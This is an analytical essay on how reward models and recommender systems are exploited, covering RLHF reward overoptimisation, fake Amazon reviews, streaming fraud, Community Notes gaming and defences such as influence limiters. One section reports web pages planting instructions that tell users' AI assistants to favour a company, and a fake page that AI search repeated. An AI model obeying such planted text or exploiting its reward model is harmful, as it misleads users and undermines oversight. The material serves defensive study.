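Companies often train language models with a reward model, a second network that scores answers. The reward model learns from pairs of answers in which people have marked the one they prefer. Its accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which it scores the preferred answer higher. Companies then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores higher.

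Optimisation can exploit a reward model even if nobody intends it to, because it strengthens whatever raises the score, whether or not people would like the result. The other parts of the attack-profit formula change too. Training acts on every score, so there are no sceptical users to persuade, and trying another answer takes only a little computing time.

Testing on held-out pairs can miss the errors that optimisation finds. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is bad but gets the highest possible score. Such answers appear in about 0.2 percent of random pairs, so they can lower measured accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. If a system generates 16 answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, it will pick a bad answer about 1.6 percent of the time. With 1,000 answers, it will do so 63 percent of the time.

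In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used one large reward model as a stand-in for human judgment and trained smaller ones to imitate it. As they optimised answers against a smaller model, the large model's scores for those answers rose at first and then fell. The peak was higher when the smaller model was closer in size to the large one, so in this case better reward models were harder to exploit.

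Later experiments found a looser connection between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the language model trained with it. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained language models to answer questions and found that moderately accurate reward models produced better language models than the most accurate reward models did. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) found a weak positive relationship, and reward models with similar accuracy could produce language models of quite different quality.

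Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that if a reward model gives nearly the same score to all the answers a language model is likely to produce, training will be very slow, however accurate the reward model is. This is because accuracy depends only on which answer in a pair gets the higher score, while training also depends on how far apart the scores are.

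In this invented example, a language model gives each of three answers a third of the time, and two reward models score them as follows.

| Answer | True quality | Score from model A | Score from model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Second | 0.9 | 0.51 | 1 |
| Third | 1 | 0.52 | 0.9 |

Model A ranks all three pairs correctly, while model B gets one of them wrong. In the simplest form of training, each step changes an answer's weight (the logarithm of its relative probability) by:

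step size × probability of the answer × (its score − average score)

Average quality starts at 0.63. After one step of size 5, it is 0.64 with model A and 0.86 with model B. Quality would eventually be higher with model A, because unlimited training would lead to the third answer with A and the second with B. But developers usually limit how far training can change a language model, partly to avoid the fall that Gao and colleagues observed.

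Multiplying model A's scores by 50 would also bring the average quality to 0.86 after one step, and some training methods do rescale scores. So the example shows that accuracy doesn't measure everything that matters for training, not that a less accurate reward model is better in itself. Slow training is also a different problem from exploitation. Widely spaced scores speed up training, but if some of the high scores are wrong, the language model will learn those mistakes faster too.

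Razin and colleagues also show that a reward model can give clearly different scores to one language model's answers and nearly equal scores to another's. A single accuracy figure cannot reveal this, because it does not depend on which language model the developers intend to train.

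## Evidence from marketplaces, streaming services and AI search

Sellers on a real marketplace decide for themselves whether manipulation is worth the money, whereas in an experiment researchers set what a manipulator can earn. Sellers also hide manipulation, so researchers usually have to guess which reviews are fake. *Essays on Platform Policies, Ratings and Innovation* (He, 2023) describes a study by He, Brett Hollenbeck and Davide Proserpio that avoided much of this guesswork by watching Amazon sellers recruit fake reviewers.

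### Buying reviews on Facebook

The sellers recruited in private Facebook groups that were easy to find by searching for "Amazon Review". Between March and October 2020, the team found about 23 of these groups on an average day. Each had around 16,000 members and 568 new review requests a day, although some people and requests probably appeared in several groups. A recruit bought the product on Amazon, posted a five-star review and got the money back through PayPal. Because the recruit had paid for the product, Amazon labelled the review a verified purchase.

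From October 2019 to June 2020, research assistants picked requests from the groups regardless of product type, found each product on Amazon, and recorded the dates of the seller's first and last requests. The team could then follow the ratings, prices and sales of about 1,500 products before, during and after the recruiting. Most were neither new nor unpopular. Their average rating was 4.4 stars, compared with 4.2 for other products in the same search results, and only 94 were in their first month on sale.

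The seller's main expense is giving the product away:

cost of a fake review = production cost + price × (sales tax + PayPal fee + Amazon's fee) + any extra payment to the reviewer

Suppose a product costs $15 to make and sells for $25 in a category where Amazon takes 8 percent. Tax and fees add about 17.5 percent of the price, so a fake review costs the seller $19.37. An ordinary sale earns $8, so 2.4 extra sales pay for the review. If the product cost $20 to make, the review would cost $24.37 and a sale would earn only $3, so the seller would need 8.1 extra sales. At a given price, fake reviews are therefore more attractive to sellers whose products cost less to make.

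### How much sales rose, and for how long

| Measure | When recruiting began | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Average of new ratings | Rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars | Back near the old level within two to four weeks |
| New reviews per week | Nearly doubled | Still higher after a month |
| Units sold per week | Rose from about 16 to 20 | Fell once recruiting stopped |
| Position in search results | Improved substantially | Little changed two months after recruiting stopped |

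These changes do not show how much the fake reviews contributed, because many sellers cut prices and bought more advertising at the same time. To isolate the effect of the reviews, the team used a temporary change in mid-March 2020, when Amazon deleted far more reviews than usual and without its usual delay. The sellers of 78 products happened to start recruiting reviewers around then, so they tried to buy reviews but got little benefit from them. The team compared these products with the 1,412 whose sellers had started at other times. Matching the two groups on age, ratings and number of reviews left 48 of the 78 products and 987 of the others.

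The team measured sales by Amazon's bestseller rank, in which a lower number means more sales. The unlucky products' rank numbers rose by 22 percent. Sellers tended to recruit reviewers when sales were falling, so the other products' numbers would have risen by roughly as much without fake reviews. Their numbers instead ended up 31 percent lower than they would have been, and 16 percent below where they started (1.22 × 0.69 ≈ 0.84). A product at the sample's median rank of 26,200 would have slipped to about 31,900 without fake reviews but climbed to about 22,000 with them.

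The direction of this effect is clearer than its size. Given the standard error, the improvement relative to the unlucky products could be anywhere from 14 to 45 percent. The purge also happened as the pandemic began to disrupt the United States. The analysis removes any change that affected all products equally in a given week, but not one that affected these 48 more than the rest.

The sales gains were short-lived, as were the campaigns, half of which lasted six days or less. Amazon eventually deleted about 43 percent of the reviews of products whose sellers were caught recruiting reviewers, compared with 23 percent for other products. Half of the deletions came more than 53 days after the review appeared, when most sellers had already finished their campaigns. Amazon also did not appear to lower the products in its search results. He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio suggest that lowering them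 when it deletes the reviews could make fake reviews unprofitable.

After sellers stopped recruiting reviewers, the share of one-star reviews rose by about 70 percent, and it was more than a fifth for products less than 60 days old. Buyers mostly complained that the products broke or were a waste of money. These sellers do not fit the economic models in which better sellers fake more reviews.

### Which businesses manipulate most

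If manipulators respond to profit, businesses with more to gain should manipulate more. Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014) tested this in *Promotional Reviews* by comparing reviews of the same hotels on TripAdvisor and Expedia. Anyone could review a hotel on TripAdvisor, but Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked through it, which made fake reviews more expensive to post.

Hotels may get better reviews on one site because its users are more generous, so the researchers also compared types of hotel. They argued that an independent hotel whose owner has no other hotels gains most from faking reviews, while a branded chain hotel whose owner has several gains least. In an invented example, five-star reviews make up 37 percent of a chain hotel's reviews on TripAdvisor and 35 percent on Expedia, compared with 40 and 35 percent for an independent hotel. More generous users on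 TripAdvisor could explain the chain hotel's gap of 2 points, but the independent hotel's gap is 3 points wider, which suggests faking.

Mayzlin and colleagues found that hotels with a strong incentive to fake reviews had a larger share of five-star reviews on TripAdvisor relative to Expedia, and that their neighbours had more one- and two-star reviews there. Some hotels therefore seem to have posted fake negative reviews of their competitors as well as fake praise for themselves. Faking negative reviews is less attractive on Amazon because the attacker has to pay full price for the competitor's product and shares the benefit with every other seller of similar goods.

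Yelp, a site for reviewing local businesses, uses software to filter out suspicious reviews. Luca and Zervas (2016), in *Fake It Till You Make It*, used the filtered reviews as a proxy for fraud and found more of them at restaurants that had low ratings, were independent or had close competitors. Low-rated restaurants have more room to improve, and a fake review has more effect on a business with few reviews. One fake five-star review raises a 3.5-star average to 3.64 if the restaurant already has ten reviews, but only to 3.51 if it has 200.

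On Amazon, too, sellers bought reviews for the products that had the most to gain. Gandhi and colleagues simulated how long the extra profit from one fake review would take to cover its cost. Most products whose sellers had bought fake reviews would break even within a few quarters. After two years, only about half of the other products would have broken even, because they already had more and better reviews.

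These findings support one step in the argument about accuracy, that a larger payoff attracts more manipulation. They come from comparing businesses with different incentives rather than platforms with different accuracy. A more accurate platform would attract more manipulation only if its accuracy raised the payoff.

### Deceived buyers and suspicious buyers

Fake reviews deceive some buyers and make others suspicious of honest ratings. To measure this suspicion, Gandhi and colleagues showed 401 people ten Amazon product pages each in July 2023 and asked how likely it was that each product's seller had bought fake reviews. Some of the products came from the Facebook groups, so the researchers could compare the guesses with whether the sellers had bought reviews. They also randomly varied the rating and number of reviews on each page.

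The average guess was 42 percent for products that had bought fake reviews and 39 percent for those that had not. In a later survey, another 100 people could read a sample of the reviews, and the two averages were almost identical, at 35.2 and 34.8 percent. People seemed to judge by the star rating instead. Among products with few reviews, their suspicion averaged about 31 percent for the lowest ratings and 49 percent for the highest. An honest seller with an excellent rating is therefore likely to face more suspicion than one with a poor rating.

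The survey's payments did not reward honest guesses as intended. Someone who answered x percent earned x cents if the product had bought fake reviews and 100 − x cents if it had not. A person who thought the chance was 40 percent could expect 52 cents for saying so (0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 60), but 60 cents for answering zero. Most people evidently didn't notice this, since the average guesses were close to 40 percent. Shoppers' exact level of suspicion is therefore uncertain, but the survey still gives good reason to think that they cannot tell which products have fake reviews.

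Gandhi and colleagues used these beliefs in their simulation of Amazon. They compared three alternatives to a market with neither fake reviews nor suspicion, letting sellers adjust their prices in each. The table gives the changes calculated from their December 2024 results.

| Situation | Buyers' welfare | Units sold by sellers who fake | Units sold by honest sellers | Amazon's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
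| Fake reviews, trusting buyers | −0.79% | +27.6% | −2.6% | +0.7% |
| No fake reviews, suspicious buyers | +0.15% | −3.0% | −1.5% | −1.7% |
| Fake reviews, suspicious buyers | −0.68% | +25.4% | −4.1% | −1.0% |

The mistakes that suspicion causes are small, because people switch to products that are almost as good. The combined loss of $0.24 per buyer mentioned earlier comes from the overview of the 2024 draft. The draft's detailed results give $0.15, which is consistent with the 0.68 percent in the table.

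The draft also claims that fake reviews slightly raise Amazon's revenue, but its own figures show a fall of about 1 percent when buyers are suspicious. In the August 2025 version, Gandhi and colleagues conclude that fake reviews ultimately harm the platform. But the 2024 figures suggest that Amazon would lose another 0.8 percent if it quietly deleted every fake, because the inflated sales would disappear while buyers remained suspicious. To benefit from removing fakes, a platform has to convince buyers that it has done so.

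In the same simulation, buyers' suspicion does not reduce the reward for faking reviews. Fake reviews raise the manipulators' sales by 27.6 percent when buyers trust ratings and by 29 percent, from 641,811 units to 829,676, when buyers are suspicious. This is probably because suspicion lowers buyers' estimates most for products with mediocre ratings. Many manipulators would have such ratings without fakes, so they have just as much reason to fake reviews when buyers are suspicious.

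In contrast, an experiment in *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare* (Akesson, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) found that fake reviews made people more likely to choose worse products, at a cost of about 12 cents for every dollar spent. In the experiment, 10,000 people in the UK chose between products, and the researchers randomly varied whether and how fake reviews appeared. The effect was smaller among people who did not trust customer reviews and larger among those who often shopped online. Axios reported one of the researchers as saying that frequent Amazon shoppers trust the site more (*Fake online reviews lead shoppers to overpay, new study says*, 2022). A short lesson about fake reviews reduced the harm by 44 percent.

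This is more direct evidence than the simulation, because Akesson and colleagues observed people's choices. But they did not randomly assign trust, so people who distrust reviews may also differ in other ways, such as how carefully they compare products. The two results can both be right. Manipulators gain nothing from people who ignore ratings, but they still have a reason to inflate ratings if people discount every rating and still prefer 4.5 stars to 3.8.

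### Fraudulent streams

On music services, manipulators fake listening instead of reviews. In *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026), the French streaming service Deezer reported receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. These tracks made up more than half of all uploads on peak days but 1 to 3 percent of streams. In 2025, up to 85 percent of streams of such tracks were fraudulent. If 85 percent were still fraudulent, genuine listening to these tracks would account for between 0.15 and 0.45 percent of all streams.

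People commit streaming fraud mainly to collect royalties. Streaming services pay for music according to how often it is played, so someone can upload many tracks and have automated accounts play them. This works even if no real listener sees the tracks in a recommendation, so a better recommender would not make the fraud more profitable.

The figures are only indirect evidence about recommendations. A service that learns what to recommend from listening records could treat automated plays as a sign of popularity, and the fraudster would then gain real listeners at no extra cost. Deezer labels AI-generated tracks and leaves them out of its recommendations, which prevents fraudsters from earning extra income this way. Leaving the tracks out also makes the low share of genuine listening hard to interpret, because people may not want these tracks or may never come across them.

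### Content planted for AI assistants

AI assistants that search the web or summarise reviews create another reason to plant content. Laboratory tests had already shown that a seller's choice of words can change what a language-model recommender suggests. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported that companies were trying to influence the assistants people use. Some websites had buttons offering to summarise a page with AI, and clicking one also instructed the user's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to favour it in future recommendations. Microsoft found more than 50 such instructions, from 31 companies in 14 industries. It did not measure how often these attempts changed a later recommendation or whether they led to sales.

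That same month, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain reported a test of AI search. He spent about 20 minutes writing a made-up ranking of technology journalists by how well they ate hot dogs. He put himself first and published it on his own website. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI search features were repeating his claims.

Germain chose a subject that nobody else had written about, so the AI systems had no honest pages to offset his. Obscure items were easy to promote in simulated attacks on rating-based recommenders for the same reason. His test does not show that one page could change the answer to a question about popular laptops, which thousands of pages discuss. But a small business may only need to influence the answer to a narrow question, such as which local firm repairs a certain machine.

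Manipulators can also benefit from an AI system they did not plan for. Amazon introduced AI summaries of customer reviews in August 2023. Zhai and Ching's preliminary draft, *AI Summaries Overrepresent Fake Reviews* (2026), explains that Amazon identifies the themes reviewers mention most and then summarises their comments on those themes. People who write fake reviews often know little about the product, so they tend to praise the same general merits. Genuine customers more often describe particular experiences, which the summary may leave out.

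Zhai and Ching compared reviews that earlier researchers had classified as fake or authentic. The fake ones mentioned 0.40 of Amazon's summary themes on average, compared with 0.21 for authentic reviews and 0.26 for authentic five-star reviews. At these rates, if a fifth of a product's reviews are fake, they supply about a third of the mentions:

(20 × 0.40) ÷ (20 × 0.40 + 80 × 0.21) ≈ 32 percent

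After the summaries appeared, the sales ranks of products with suspicious reviews improved by an average of 20 percent, while the ranks of products sold by Amazon itself worsened by about 10 percent. Amazon's products served as a comparison group because Amazon rarely fakes reviews. But they differ from other sellers' products in many other ways, so their sales may have followed a different trend for unrelated reasons. This makes the evidence about sales less convincing than the evidence about the themes.

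A feature that makes reviews easier to use can therefore make fake ones more influential. A seller who bought 20 reviews before 2023 may have gained from the summaries without spending more.

### Laws that raise the cost

Governments can make manipulation less profitable by raising its cost. A US Federal Trade Commission rule against buying and selling fake reviews took effect in October 2024, with penalties of up to almost $52,000 per violation, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *How Fake Customer Reviews on Amazon Distort Markets*. The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has banned fake reviews since April 2025. It also requires businesses that publish reviews to take reasonable steps against fakes, and the regulator can fine offenders up to 10 percent of their worldwide turnover.

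A penalty deters sellers only if they think they might have to pay it. The seller of the $25 product that costs $15 to make needed 2.4 extra sales to pay for a fake review. A 1-in-10,000 chance of a $52,000 penalty adds $5.20 to the expected cost and raises the extra sales needed to 3.1. If the chance were 1 in 1,000, the seller would need 8.9 extra sales, and many campaigns would stop being worthwhile.

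Many of the sellers who bought reviews on Facebook may be unlikely to pay a fine. He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio found trademark records for the sellers of about 70 percent of the products in their sample, and 84 percent of those products came from sellers in China, where US and UK regulators have less power to collect fines. The UK's duty on platforms avoids this problem because it applies to the business that publishes the review. If the duty leads a platform to delete fake reviews within days instead of months, sellers lose most of the benefit even if no regulator finds them.

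These laws fit content planted for AI assistants to find less well. A company that writes a web page praising its own product has not necessarily posted a fake review, even if it wrote the page for an assistant. But the US rule forbids a company from presenting a review site it controls as independent, which could cover some of the "best product" lists that companies publish about themselves.

### Undetected fraud and growing platforms

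Researchers can count only the fraud that somebody has noticed. The Amazon sample leaves out sellers who recruited through more private channels, which may be one reason it contains almost no well-known brands. Yelp's filtered reviews leave out fakes that got past the filter and include some honest reviews that looked suspicious.

Counts of detected fraud can rank platforms in the wrong order. Suppose one platform has 1,000 fake reviews and catches 80 percent, while another has 2,000 and catches 30 percent. The first reports 800 fakes and the second 600, although the second has twice as many. If platforms with accurate recommenders are also better at detecting fraud, they can appear to attract more fraud even when they do not.

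Popularity also makes it harder to tell whether accuracy affects fraud. As a platform grows, it collects more data, which can make its recommendations more accurate, and more people come to rely on it. If the number of users doubles while the exposure gain and the follow rate stay the same, the income from an attack doubles too, so a rise in fraud after an improvement in accuracy could be due entirely to growth. Growth can also hide an effect of accuracy, because each fake review counts for less among more honest ones.

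A platform could separate these explanations by introducing a more accurate recommender in randomly chosen product categories. Researchers could then count requests for fake reviews in outside groups, as He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio did, and compare the categories with and without the change. These counts wouldn't rely on the platform's own fraud detection, which might improve at the same time as its recommendations.

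## What designers should measure besides accuracy

Suppose a shop is choosing between two recommenders. System A has a recall of 0.20 and System B has 0.22, so B does better on a standard offline test. The shop then adds 100 fake accounts to a copy of its data, retrains both systems and counts how many more of its 200,000 users would see a target product. A fake account costs $5, and the product's seller earns $8 on each sale.

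| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Exposure gain | 1 point (2,000 users) | 4 points (8,000 users) |
| Follow rate | 2% | 2.5% |
| Extra sales | 40 | 200 |
| Gain before cost | $320 | $1,600 |
| Attack profit | −$180 | $1,100 |
| Break-even cost per account | $3.20 | $16 |

The break-even cost per account is the price at which the manipulator neither gains nor loses:

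break-even cost = users × exposure gain × follow rate × profit per sale ÷ number of fake accounts

*Precision Profile Pollution Attack on Sequential Recommenders via Influence Function* (2024) asserts that only a high-precision recommender can promote a target item to many users, which increases what an attack earns. System B fits that description, but its follow rate explains little of the difference in earnings between attacks on A and B. If B kept its follow rate but had A's exposure gain, an attack would bring the manipulator only $400, which is $100 less than it cost. The shop's main problem is B's sensitivity, which the shop may be able to reduce without giving up the extra recall.

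### Exposure gain per fake account

Each fake account reaches 20 more users on A and 80 more on B. A designer can get these figures by running the kind of simulated attack described earlier with many target items. The survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (2024) lists other common measures, including the improvement in the target's rank and the change in its predicted rating. Those are less useful here because they can improve without the product appearing on anyone's list.

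The average gain per account depends on the size of the attack. Suppose the first 25 of 100 accounts produce half of B's exposure gain, worth $800, or $32 per account. A shop that raised the price of an account to $17 would make the 100-account attack unprofitable, but a manipulator could still make $375 by buying 25 accounts for $425. Designers should test several attack sizes and use the highest break-even cost they find.

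The results of an attack test also depend on which items the attack tries to promote. In the early simulations, films with few ratings were the easiest to promote. *Precision Profile Pollution Attack on Sequential Recommenders via Influence Function* found that popular items were easier to promote when the attack altered users' recorded histories. On one recommender, its strongest attack raised a ranking score from 0.202 to 0.639 for popular targets, but only from 0.005 to 0.008 for obscure ones. A test that used only obscure targets would have missed most of the danger.

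The number of accounts an attack needs can also depend on the size of the dataset. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) studied public rankings of AI models based on users' votes, and found that the number of manipulations needed to promote a model grows roughly in proportion to the amount of data. If a recommender behaved the same way, an attack that took 100 accounts on a tenth of the data would take about 1,000 on all of it. Prediction methods that use only a few neighbours may not follow this pattern, so a designer should test at two or three dataset sizes before extrapolating.

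### Attack profit and the price of an account

To calculate attack profit, a designer also needs the follow rate for products that manipulation has put on the list. The ordinary follow rate probably overestimates this, because the system shows products to people it expects to like them. The designer could get a better estimate by showing a small share of users a randomly chosen product in one position on the list.

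Prices for fake accounts are easier to find. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) describes an index of what vendors charge to verify fake accounts by text message. Over the year to July 2025, the average price was $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the UK and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers must show photo ID. The global average for verifying an Amazon account was $0.12.

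The $5 in the example is therefore close to the Japanese price. At 26 cents each, 100 accounts would cost $26, and even the attack on System A would make $294. However, a working account can cost more than the listed price. When the Cambridge team tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21 percent of the time with one large provider and over 90 percent with another. At 26 cents per attempt, including failures, a working account would cost about $1.24 with the first provider. Manipulators also have to pay for the time or software to use the accounts.

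Reusing accounts lowers the cost again. If the same 100 accounts could promote ten products on A, each as effectively as the first, the manipulator would spend $500 to gain $3,200. A designer needs to know how many campaigns a typical fake account survives, because a cost calculated for a single campaign can make a system look safer than it is.

*Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) estimated these costs for X's Community Notes. X users write notes that correct misleading posts, and other users rate the notes. X shows a note publicly only if people who usually disagree with each other support it. The researchers, most of whom work on Community Notes, simulated accounts that appeared to hold opposing views because of how they rated old notes. These accounts could then all support the same note.

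The core algorithm would have published up to 10.7 percent of the notes with below-median scores after fewer than ten such ratings. Ten accounts at $3 a month each and ten ratings at 5 cents each would cost $30.50. These figures don't account for X's other safeguards, some of which look for groups of accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes.

### How to keep System B's accuracy

The shop can make the 100-account attack on B unprofitable by raising the cost of an account above $16 or by cutting the exposure gain below 1.25 points. It could also combine smaller changes, such as raising the cost to $10 and cutting the gain below 2.5 points.

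Designers can raise the cost of a fake review by counting ratings only from people who have bought the product. In the earlier example, where the seller earned $8 on each sale of a $25 product, each fake review cost $19.37, more than the $16 that B's manipulator could afford. This rule also excludes honest customers who bought the product elsewhere.

Designers can also limit how often manipulators can choose what to rate. Selvam and colleagues calculate that if only a random 1 percent of users could rate each note, an attacker would need 100 times as many accounts, raising the cost to about $3,000. X adopted a related check that keeps everyone's ratings. It recalculates each note's score using only ratings from contributors X asked to rate it, and withholds the note if the two scores differ too much. A shop could check products the same way. If it invited a random quarter of users to rate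 each product, a manipulator would need about 400 accounts to get 100 invitations. At $5 each, the accounts would cost $2,000, more than the $1,600 the attack on B brings in.

Detecting fake ratings has a similar effect. Vu, Papaioannou and Aberer (2010), in *Impact of Trust Management and Information Sharing to Adversarial Cost*, analyse a site that ranks items by positive ratings minus negative ones. If honest raters never make mistakes, the number of fake accounts needed to lift a bad item above the top one is:

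fake accounts = (honest ratings of the top item + honest ratings of the bad item) ÷ (1 − detection rate)

Suppose the top item has 300 honest ratings, all positive, and the bad one has 100, all negative. Without detection, a manipulator who only praises the bad item needs 400 accounts. Detecting half of the fake ratings raises this to 800, detecting 90 percent to 4,000, and detecting 95 percent to 8,000. Improving an already good detector can therefore help a lot. Vu and colleagues also prove that two sites can make attacks harder by sharing what they detect, assuming, among other things, that manipulators reuse accounts on both.

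To reduce B's sensitivity directly, the shop could give less weight to data that sellers can easily change, and keep that weight low even when refitting the model would raise it. It should then measure recall again. Several methods in the simulated attacks reduced sensitivity with little or no loss of accuracy, but none did so on every dataset.

### Accuracy after people respond

Offline recall does not measure how well B will work once sellers and users adapt to it. To measure that, the shop could introduce B in randomly chosen product categories, wait a few months and compare its predictions with customers' opinions. If a live trial is too risky, the shop could pay volunteers to game a test version, as Björkegren and colleagues did in Kenya.

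The opinions used to check predictions must come from people who have not seen those predictions, because seeing them could influence their ratings. A shop could hide predictions from a random sample of customers and ask them to rate what they bought. A trial that ends before sellers learn how the new system works measures little more than historical accuracy.

### Users' loss from bad recommendations

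Users' loss is the value of what they would have chosen without a bad recommendation, minus the value of what they chose. If each buyer of the promoted product is $6 worse off than with the product they would otherwise have bought, the attack costs buyers $240 on A and $1,200 on B. The attack on A harms buyers even though the manipulator loses money, so designers should not assume that an unprofitable attack is harmless.

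To estimate this loss, a shop could show a random group of users lists calculated without the accounts it suspects, then compare their returns, complaints and repeat purchases with those of other users. Low return rates can be misleading, because people may keep a mediocre product if they don't know a better one exists. The estimate also depends heavily on the method, as Gandhi and colleagues' simulation of Amazon found a much smaller loss from fake reviews than the UK shopping experiment did. The designer should also count the loss when a strict filter hides a good product, because otherwise the strictest filter will always look best.

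### How often people use each rating label

Designers can count how often people use each label, such as each number of stars, with very little effort. These counts can show when a scale no longer separates good items from bad ones, as in Nguyen's model when nearly every seller displayed a perfect score.

Community Notes users had given 126.9 million ratings by January 2025. About 60 percent were "Helpful", 37 percent "Not Helpful" and only 3 percent "Somewhat Helpful", so the three-label scale works almost like a yes-or-no vote. Only 7.9 percent of notes had reached "Helpful" status, because a note needs support from people with different views as well as favourable ratings.

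A rise in five-star ratings could mean that products have improved or that someone is manipulating the ratings, so a designer needs independent evidence of quality, such as audits. A normal mix of labels doesn't rule out manipulation, because fake accounts can imitate real users. The ones Selvam and colleagues simulated chose whichever label a real person with the intended views would probably have given.

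A negative rating can even raise a note's score. The algorithm roughly fits a line through users' ratings, with their viewpoints on the horizontal axis, and uses the line's height at the neutral point, 0, as the note's score. Suppose everyone who has rated a note is at −0.5 and gave it a 1. If someone at −1 then gives it a 0, a line through both points reaches 2 at the neutral point. The real algorithm limits such extreme results, but a negative rating can still raise the score.

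### How an influence limiter works

A designer can also limit the damage from fake accounts without identifying them. Resnick and Sami (2008), in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, describe an algorithm that gives new raters very little influence and lets them earn more by improving predictions. It works separately for each user who receives recommendations, or for each group that gets the same ones:

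1. The operator chooses n, the number of fake accounts to guard against, and c, the total damage to allow. Each rater starts with an allowance of c/n.
2. When someone rates an item, the algorithm records how far the rating moves the prediction for Alice.
3. If Alice later rates the item herself, the algorithm checks whether that change made the prediction better or worse. It adds any improvement to the rater's allowance and subtracts any harm.
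4. The algorithm limits the rater's influence on the next item so that the worst possible harm is no more than the current allowance.

Suppose the operator sets n to 100 and c to 1, and measures damage as squared error. Each rater starts with an allowance of 0.01. The system predicts a 50 percent chance that Alice will like a book, and with full influence, a new rater's opinion would raise this to 90 percent. One simple way to apply the limit is to move the prediction only 1 percent of the way, to 50.4 percent. If Alice likes the book, the squared error falls by about 0.004, and the rater's allowance rises to 0.014. If she dislikes it, the allowance falls to 0.006.

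A rater who keeps making predictions worse can do at most 0.01 of damage in total, so 100 fake accounts can do at most 1, which is equivalent to making one perfect prediction completely wrong. This limit holds however many honest raters there are, and a rater gains the most influence by rating honestly.

The guarantee covers only net damage, so an account can gain influence by rating many items accurately and then use that influence to promote one bad product. Alice would be no worse off overall than the limit allows, but the seller might still make a profit. The algorithm also counts only the immediate effect of a rating, so fake accounts could mislead it with ratings that do harm only after other people have rated the item. An operator using an influence limiter should still measure the exposure gain for individual products.

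### The honest information it discards

The limiter cannot distinguish a new honest rater from a new fake one, so it gives little weight to either one's ratings at first. In the example, under the same conditions, an honest rater's allowance grows by up to 40 percent with each correct rating and reaches full influence after 15 correct ratings in a row. Guarding against 10,000 fake accounts instead of 100 would raise this only to 29, because the allowance grows by multiplication.

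Resnick and Sami prove that the information lost from each honest rater is at most proportional to the logarithm of n/c. They also prove that every algorithm with the same guarantee must lose about this much in the worst case. This is because random guessers sometimes look like experts. If accounts guess at random whether Alice will like each book, about one in 1,000 will be right ten times in a row, and about one in a million will be right 20 times in a row. An algorithm that trusted raters after ten correct answers would be safe against a few fake accounts but not against a million.

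No useful recommender can therefore be safe against an unlimited number of fake accounts. The price of an account matters even to a platform with an influence limiter, because it determines how many accounts a manipulator can afford and how much information from honest users the platform must give up.

The loss is greatest where people rate few items. In the example, a rater would have only about 5 percent of full influence after five correct ratings. With data as sparse as the Amazon beauty ratings described earlier, a limiter this strict would discard nearly all the information in most honest customers' ratings.

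### Removing influential users or reducing their weight

An influence limiter restricts new raters, but platforms may also worry about accounts that are already influential. Seminario tested ways to deal with them, using a million film ratings by 6,040 people. He added 300 fake accounts modelled on influential users, each promoting a film with no more than one honest rating. Before the attack, the film was in nobody's top 40. The table shows how many users had it there afterwards.

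| Treatment of the 300 most influential accounts, real and fake | Users shown the film |
|---|---|
| None | About 81% |
| Remove them all | Over 80% |
| Cut their weight to a tenth | 81% |
| Let only a random tenth of them count | 22% |
| Give them no weight | 16% |

Seminario concludes that reducing influential users' influence works better than removing them. His results fully support this only for the method that counts fewer of these users. Cutting everyone's weight to a tenth did almost nothing. This makes sense for a new film rated only by fake users, because the system takes a weighted average, and multiplying every weight by the same number leaves that average unchanged.

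Removing the 300 most influential accounts failed because some fake accounts were not among them and stayed in the data. Giving the same 300 accounts no weight worked much better, probably because they still take up places among a user's 50 nearest neighbours, while removing them lets the remaining fakes take those places. If this is right, a smaller neighbourhood might give much of the same protection.

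Reducing influence made predictions less accurate because many of the influential users were real. But unlike removal, it lets honest users whom the system wrongly flags keep getting recommendations.

Seminario also combined accuracy and robustness into one score to compare these treatments. The score averages the prediction error and the share of users shown the film, then multiplies the result by a factor for the strength of the treatment. He treats higher scores as better, but at any given strength, a larger error or a more successful attack raises the score. The separate figures are a better guide, and this problem is a good reason for designers to report accuracy and robustness side by side.

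### Frameworks that report accuracy and robustness together

*Towards Reliable Recommender Systems for Rating Data* (2024) compares methods by both their prediction performance without an attack and how far fake profiles shift their predictions. Its own method kept the average shift close to zero in attacks meant to lower a film's ratings.

*Balancing Accuracy Robustness and Explainability in E-Commerce Recommender Systems* (Alohali, 2026) adds a third measure: whether the system's explanations of its recommendations stay the same under attack. Alohali added 20 fake profiles to data from 9,716 Amazon users. Recommendations of the target item rose by 47 percent under SVD, which uses hidden factors, and by 143 percent under NeuMF, a neural network.

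These two results are hard to compare because percentage increases depend on the starting number. A 143 percent rise from 10 users adds about 14 users, fewer than the 47 added by a 47 percent rise from 100. Tests of three very different systems on one dataset also cannot establish the inherent trade-off between accuracy, robustness and explainability that Alohali describes. Other experiments have found changes that improve both accuracy and robustness.

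*Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) offers a more useful pair of measures for language models that choose between options. It compares accuracy before and after someone adds biasing content to a worse option, and it counts how often the model picks that option. Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 cases before the change and 75 afterwards, but now picks the promoted option in 20. Accuracy falls by only 5 points because the model was already wrong in 15 of those 20 cases. If it had picked the promoted option only twice before the change, that option has gained 18 choices.

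*ANTIDOTE* (2026) introduces ARSBench, a benchmark for shopping assistants that search for products and then rank them. It covers 20 product categories from each of two Chinese shopping sites, JD and Taobao, and tests recommendation quality, which a language model judges, and resistance to manipulated reviews. Designers who copy this approach should check that the judge doesn't rely on the manipulated reviews, since it could then make the same mistakes as the assistant.

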